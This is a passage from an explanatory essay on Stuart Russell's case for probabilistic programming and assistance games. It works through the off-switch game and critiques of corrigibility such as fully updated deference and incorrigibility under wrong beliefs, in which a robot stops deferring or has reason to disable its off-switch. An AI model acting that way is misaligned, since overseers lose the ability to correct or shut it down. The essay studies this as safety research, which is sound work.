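In the same essay, Russell predicted that within ten years AI research would move away from "end-to-end deep learning", in which a single trained network does everything from the raw input to the final output. He expected a return to systems built from separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would connect these systems to images and other raw data. He thought this shift likely but acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed.

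He gave six reasons:

1. Deep learning performs poorly in some respects. It often fails on unfamiliar cases, picks up accidental patterns, and needs far more examples than a person does.
2. These problems might sink flagship projects such as self-driving cars.
3. If we can describe a system as having knowledge and reasoning with it, we gain rigor, transparency and modularity.
4. Circuits, which include neural networks, are a poor medium for general knowledge.
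5. A learner needs prior knowledge to generalize reliably from a few examples.
6. It is very useful to be able to improve a system by telling it something instead of collecting more training data.

Nearly five years into that decade, the pendulum has not swung back. The strongest AI systems are large neural networks, and they have improved far more than the essay suggested they would. Russell described the language systems of the time as brittle and often parrot-like, and thought it too optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning in many disciplines, the best score in the original paper by Phan and colleagues (2025) was 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2 percent for a model that could use tools.

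Logic has come back, but not in the role Russell expected. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into formal language. Russell forecast that the logical and probabilistic parts would do the reasoning and the network would supply them with perceptions. In AlphaProof, the network did much of the reasoning and the logical system checked it without using probability theory.

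This affects several of the six reasons. The fourth extends Russell's complaint about propositional logic, made in Appendix C, to neural networks. A network that can write in a formal language partly avoids this problem, since it can state a rule once for all objects. The sixth reason is also weaker now because people can give a language model new knowledge in writing, without retraining it.

The third reason has held up better. A proof checker lets us trust a result without understanding the network that found it, but only if somebody can state exactly what counts as correct. Mathematicians can do that for a theorem, but nobody has done it for driving safely through Tempe. The second reason was always awkward, because Russell's example of the modular approach is Waymo, a self-driving car project. If Waymo does well, that supports the design he prefers, but it also weakens the second reason,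 because one flagship project didn't fail.

The decade runs until 2032, so the forecast could still come true. But that would take a large change of direction, and most developments since 2022 are evidence against it.

### Where new concepts come from

Russell had already identified a serious weakness in his own alternative. On page 84 of *Human Compatible*, he writes that probabilistic programming systems can use prior knowledge when they learn, "but we do not yet have effective methods for generating new concepts and relationships". He and Milch had listed this as an open problem in 2007.

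His example in the book is a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that players sometimes move three or four pieces when their two dice match, but never more than two otherwise. If it can define a new concept, doubles, it can replace six rules with one. Programs can do this in simple cases, but in more complicated ones there are far too many possible concepts to search through.

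Deep networks do better here, as Russell acknowledged two pages later. When they learn to recognize images, they usually find useful intermediate features such as eyes, legs and stripes, although their learning algorithms are very simple. He thought that if researchers understood how this happens, they could apply the same approach to the richer languages that science needs.

Still, Russell argued that learning from data alone could never be enough. His example was LIGO, the observatory that in 2015 detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes. He wrote that no neural network could have gone straight from all the sensory data in human history to that discovery. The scientists succeeded because they started with the physics that earlier scientists had built up over time.

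This is a strong argument against a machine that learns only from sensors, but a much weaker one against a language model. Russell points out that later scientists had no access to the original experiences of earlier ones, only to the findings and theories they wrote down in books and papers. Language models train on the same kind of writing, so they too start from concepts that people have already formed. This doesn't settle whether they can add new concepts as good as mass or the electron.

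Russell was less committed to one design in 2019 than he sounds in 2022. On page 272 he writes that a capable program will need something at least as expressive as first-order logic, but that this might end up inside probabilistic systems, deep learning systems, or a hybrid yet to be invented.

### The argument from safety

Probabilistic programs are easier to check than neural networks, so one might prefer them even if neural networks remain more capable. This is the thinking behind a project that Russell began as a 2022 fellow of AI2050, a program run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' web page for the project, *Stuart Russell*, describes probabilistic programming as a possible route to "provably safe general-purpose AI" and as an "alternative bet to modern deep learning". The plan is to combine expressive PPLs, a theory of how to build agents from components, and formal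 verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

The argument is that if each part of a system has a defined meaning, people can inspect it on its own and prove things about how the parts behave together. *Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (2015) points out, for example, that many of NET-VISA's numbers have a physical meaning, such as the probability that a certain station will detect a certain type of wave. A seismologist who doubts one of these probabilities can compare it with the station's records. Nobody can check a single weight in a large neural network this way, because it has no such meaning by itself.

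Explicit assumptions also make failures easier to diagnose. The model treats seismic events as independent, but after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, aftershocks near Japan came at five times the normal rate for the whole Earth. Arora and colleagues could identify exactly which assumption had failed, and they proposed continually adjusting the expected rate for each place based on recent events.

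The same example shows the limit of the argument. One could give a valid proof that a program draws the right conclusions from the assumption that events are independent, but aftershocks would still violate that assumption. The proof covers only the model, so someone still has to establish that the model is close enough to the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Russell and others, faces this difficulty on a larger scale. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification, given the model. A probabilistic program could serve as the world model, but for a machine that acts in society, it would have to cover far more than rock, waves and detectors, including how people will respond to what the machine does. A modeler can leave room for error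 when they know what kind of surprise to allow for, as NET-VISA does by reserving 0.1 percent of its probability for events in unexpected places.

The AI2050 project's papers are also more mixed than its description. Of the five on the project's page, one is about whether a chess-playing neural network plans ahead, and another is about generating programs with diffusion, a deep learning technique. Only one, *SMCP3* (2023), by Lew, Matheos and colleagues, is about probabilistic programming. It deals with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps many weighted guesses about the state of the world and revises them as evidence comes in. The method works well only if it has a good way of proposing new guesses. With SMCP3, a programmer can write that step as a probabilistic program too, and the system calculates the weights. This would have spared the builders of a system like NET-VISA some of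 the mathematics, but they would still have had to find a good way to guess an earthquake's location.

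## Does a machine uncertain about human preferences need probabilistic programs?

A machine that acts among people needs a model of what they want as well as a model of the world. One can argue from that need to probabilistic programming in five steps:

1. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
2. A machine should therefore hold a probability distribution over what they want.
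3. Human behavior is evidence that updates this distribution.
4. Preferences concern an open-ended world of people, things and events, so the distribution needs an expressive language.
5. Probabilistic programming languages supply one.

In an essay on the problem of control, Russell writes that outside the laboratory there is "very little chance" that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them.

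The last two steps are a reconstruction from remarks Russell made on different subjects. On page 202 of *Human Compatible*, he writes that a robot's initial uncertainty must allow for an unbounded number of unknown attributes that a person might care about. The book's note on unknown attributes cites work on learning with irrelevant attributes, not work on PPLs. In his 2022 essay, he writes that a PPL can efficiently represent any probability model that any other formalism can, but he was surveying AI methods there, not discussing preferences.

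### Why uncertainty makes a machine defer

Russell's off-switch game comes from *Provably Beneficial AI*, the eighth chapter of *Human Compatible*. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel at that price, so it spreads its probability evenly over values from −40 to +60. It can book at once, drop the plan (value 0), or explain the plan and let Harriet veto it.

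Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range. If the robot waits, there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet vetoes the plan, which is worth 0, and a 60 percent chance that she lets it go ahead, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a 40 percent chance and would be worth −20 on average.

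A note to the chapter proves the general result. Let P(u) be the probability density that the robot gives to the value u. The expected utilities of acting at once, EU(a), and of deferring to Harriet, EU(d), are:

- EU(a) = ∫ u P(u) du, over all values of u
- EU(d) = ∫ u P(u) du, over positive values of u only

Harriet's veto replaces every negative value with zero, so EU(d) ≥ EU(a). The two are equal only if negative values have zero probability, which means the robot is certain that she has no reason to object.

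The proof assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience Harriet and that she never makes a mistake. Russell notes that the robot defers less if either assumption fails. In the hotel example, it would book without asking if the interruption reduced the value to Harriet by more than 8. If she gave the wrong answer with probability e, waiting would be worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than about 31 percent of the time. Russell thinks this is right, since a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway.

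None of this requires a probabilistic program. The robot is uncertain about a single number, u, and the proof holds for any distribution P(u), however a computer stores it.

### Behavior as evidence

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, and another example in the chapter shows how a robot can learn from what a person does. Harriet values a paperclip and a staple at amounts that add up to $1, and the robot initially treats every split as equally likely. She makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

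Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But the robot would respond with 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. So she makes one of each. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, she does this whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her. At 44.6 cents, 92 staples are worth almost exactly $51. The robot doesn't learn the exact value of a paperclip to her, but it learns enough to make the same choice it would make if it knew.

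A robot that expected Harriet to ignore its presence would wrongly conclude that she valued the two items exactly equally. To infer her preferences from her behavior, the robot also needs a model of how she chooses.

### When the robot rules out the truth

Suppose the robot is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when the true figure is 12. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses because the paperclips are worth 48 cents to her and the staple 88. But the robot has ruled out 12 cents, so it has to treat her refusal as a mistake. That mistake would cost her 25 cents if a paperclip were worth 25 cents, and 50 cents if it were worth 30.

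In Russell's model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more costly, so the refusal is evidence for 25 cents over 30 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra 25 cents of cost makes a mistake ten times rarer. Three refusals then multiply the odds of 25 cents against 30 cents by a thousand. Eventually the robot becomes certain of 25 cents and stops asking permission, even though its objective is wrong.

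Russell's remedy is never to rule out a logically possible preference. The prior can cover every number, including negative ones in case Harriet would pay to get rid of her staples. But such a prior still fails if she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends, since no single number describes this. It also misses concerns that nobody thought to list. Russell imagines a robot whose model of Harriet's preferences includes sea level, temperature and rainfall but omits the color of the sky. Such a robot would turn the sky orange for a slightly better climate.

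Russell wants the robot to allow for unknown attributes, and to infer that one is affecting her choices when it cannot otherwise explain them. In 2019 he knew of no working example. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for a 2017 talk, had already listed as a current research topic robots that are unaware of some dimensions of human utility.

An expressive language solves part of this problem. It can easily state a preference that depends on the day of the week. An open-universe program can also leave the number of attributes open, as the urn program does with the number of balls, and give each one an unknown weight. An unknown attribute is a placeholder that lets the robot infer that Harriet cares about something else, which is a good reason to ask before acting. But the robot cannot work out that the something else is the color of the sky unless someone has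 written the program to represent that color and how the robot's actions would change it.

### Whether the deference lasts

Critics have asked what happens when the robot has learned all it can. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research center, summarized two versions of this objection in the *Alignment Newsletter*. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about "fully updated deference", which says that a robot that cannot reduce its uncertainty any further will maximize the average of the objectives it still considers possible. That amounts to having a fixed objective, so the robot once again has a reason to disable its off-switch.

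The other is Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original name for assistance games), which deals with a robot whose beliefs about human preferences are wrong. Carey argues that an off-switch is meant for when all other safety measures have failed, so it should not depend on the robot's beliefs being right.

Russell accepts the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's argument. He writes that if no further evidence about the objective can arrive, averaging over the uncertainty gives an equivalent problem with a definite objective. In the book, he asks whether the robot will eventually stop deferring and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is harmless because a robot whose prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences will eventually learn them, and she will never want to switch it off. The second yes refers to the robot that becomes certain of 25 cents.

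Shah similarly replies that a robot with correct beliefs and nothing left to learn should already know that people do not like to be killed. Shah thinks the objections are worrying only if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior, "which is quite a strong claim". Shah says Russell's remedy could be a prior that starts with simple hypotheses and adds more when those explain the data badly. It might end with a "universal prior", which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Shah doubts that this is computationally feasible, and does not see how it would handle preferences that change over time.

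These replies answer Yudkowsky as long as the robot's model is sound, but they don't answer Carey, who is concerned with what happens when the model is wrong. For example, a robot might be certain that the hotel is worth between +5 and +60 to Harriet when in fact she would hate it. The robot would calculate that it gains nothing by asking her, so it would book the room.

It is also not enough for the prior to include the truth if the robot misunderstands how people act. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The next block must go on the side if the person wants shape A, but can go on the side or on top if she wants shape B. The robot assumes that she ignores it and chooses at random among the moves that suit her goal.

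She wants A and puts a block on the side. In the robot's model, that move is twice as likely if she wants A as if she wants B, so the odds of A double. If the robot started with a 30 percent probability that she wants A, it reaches only 46 percent and finishes shape B. Whenever it starts below one third, nothing she does can stop it from building the wrong shape. Russell's harmless "yes" applies to the long run, but this task ends after two more blocks.

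A robot that expects her to choose informative moves does better. If she wanted B, she would have put the block on top, where the robot could not misread it, so a block on the side means she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a certain class of games. Both robots use Bayesian updating and consider the same two shapes, and a PPL could express either one's model of the person, but the programmer has to choose the right model.

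### A probabilistic program that infers goals

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) model a person as a probabilistic program. Their system, CLIPS, uses inverse planning, which works backwards from people's actions to the goals that would explain them. The program picks a goal at random and computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, which the person follows with occasional mistakes. Sometimes the person also speaks, in which case the program selects a few important steps from the plan and a language model puts them into English.

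CLIPS infers the person's goal by listing every possible goal and updating the probability of each with Bayes' rule, using the person's actions and words as evidence. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It does not count its own actions as evidence, because otherwise an assistant that had not moved yet might infer that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four gems, many of them behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one puzzle with three red keys, the person asks for a red key, and CLIPS works out which one would help them reach the gem they seem to want. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each method assigned to the true goal.

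| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74 | 63 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 55 | 37 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 31 | 25 |
| GPT-4V | 29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 67 | not tested |

CLIPS did better than the average human participant on the gem puzzles. The comparison with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, is weak evidence about current models.

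The results show that a probabilistic program can make good use of ambiguous words and actions, but not that it can cope with open-ended preferences, because the researchers had listed every goal in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach breaks down when there are too many goals, plans and commands, and they suggest sequential Monte Carlo for those cases. CLIPS also relies on a neural network to model how people phrase their requests, which would be the hardest part to write by hand.

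### Neural networks and 10^400 houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, used neural networks in *AssistanceZero* (2025) to handle far more possible goals than earlier assistance games, which had fewer than 20. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the design. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible houses.

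A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs: a choice of action for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each type of block in each place. The block probabilities are the assistant's belief about the goal. A search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these outputs to plan ahead. AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house, while a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time, built at most 7 percent.

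The researchers also learned their model of the person from data. Simulated builders that only maximized reward predicted real people's actions poorly. The best ones combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions. When paired with one of these, AssistanceZero cut the building actions its partner needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut them only to 241.

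In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is strong evidence that a machine doesn't need a PPL to handle a huge range of possible preferences. But all 10^400 goals are arrangements of ten block types in a fixed space, so the network cannot represent preferences of any other kind, such as a person's wish to build the roof without help.

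It also cannot represent the belief that the roof is either all wood or all stone, as a probabilistic program could, because it gives separate probabilities for each place. This does little harm in a game that scores each block separately, but it would matter for preferences about how things go together.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with written descriptions of tasks as the possible goals. That would give the assistant an expressive language for preferences, but the language would be ordinary English.

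Later work by Russell and others at Berkeley is more theoretical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. However, the running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithms can't handle anything like 10^400 of them. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm.

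### Goals that nobody listed

Ma, Qu and colleagues argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) that assistance games need an open-ended set of goals. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was lead author of the papers that introduced CIRL and the off-switch game. Their "open-universe assistance games" build on a framework that Russell helped develop for planning among unknown objects, but replace the objects with goals. These goals can change during a conversation. For example, a shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and then add "no dairy".

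Their system uses a language model, not a PPL, to represent these goals. The model proposes goals in English, drops the unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. A simple formula turns the wins and losses into probabilities. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always chose the right answer when the researchers made sure it was among the candidates. When a model had to generate the candidates, accuracy fell to 33 percent, slightly below the 37 percent a model scored by answering directly. A system that weighs its hypotheses well can still go wrong if the right one is missing, as with Russell's robot and the paperclips.

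In tests with simulated users on shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that kept no explicit list of goals, though it cost slightly more.

A language model can also write hypotheses as programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), it generates programs that might describe another agent's behavior, and Bayesian inference weights them by how well they predict the agent's actions. The method in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intent behind a demonstration as an open-ended Python program. Because nobody has to list these hypotheses in advance, an oversight is less likely to rule out the correct one.

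A program that predicts what people do may not identify what they want. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of elevators, and a machine designed to help them would need to know which.
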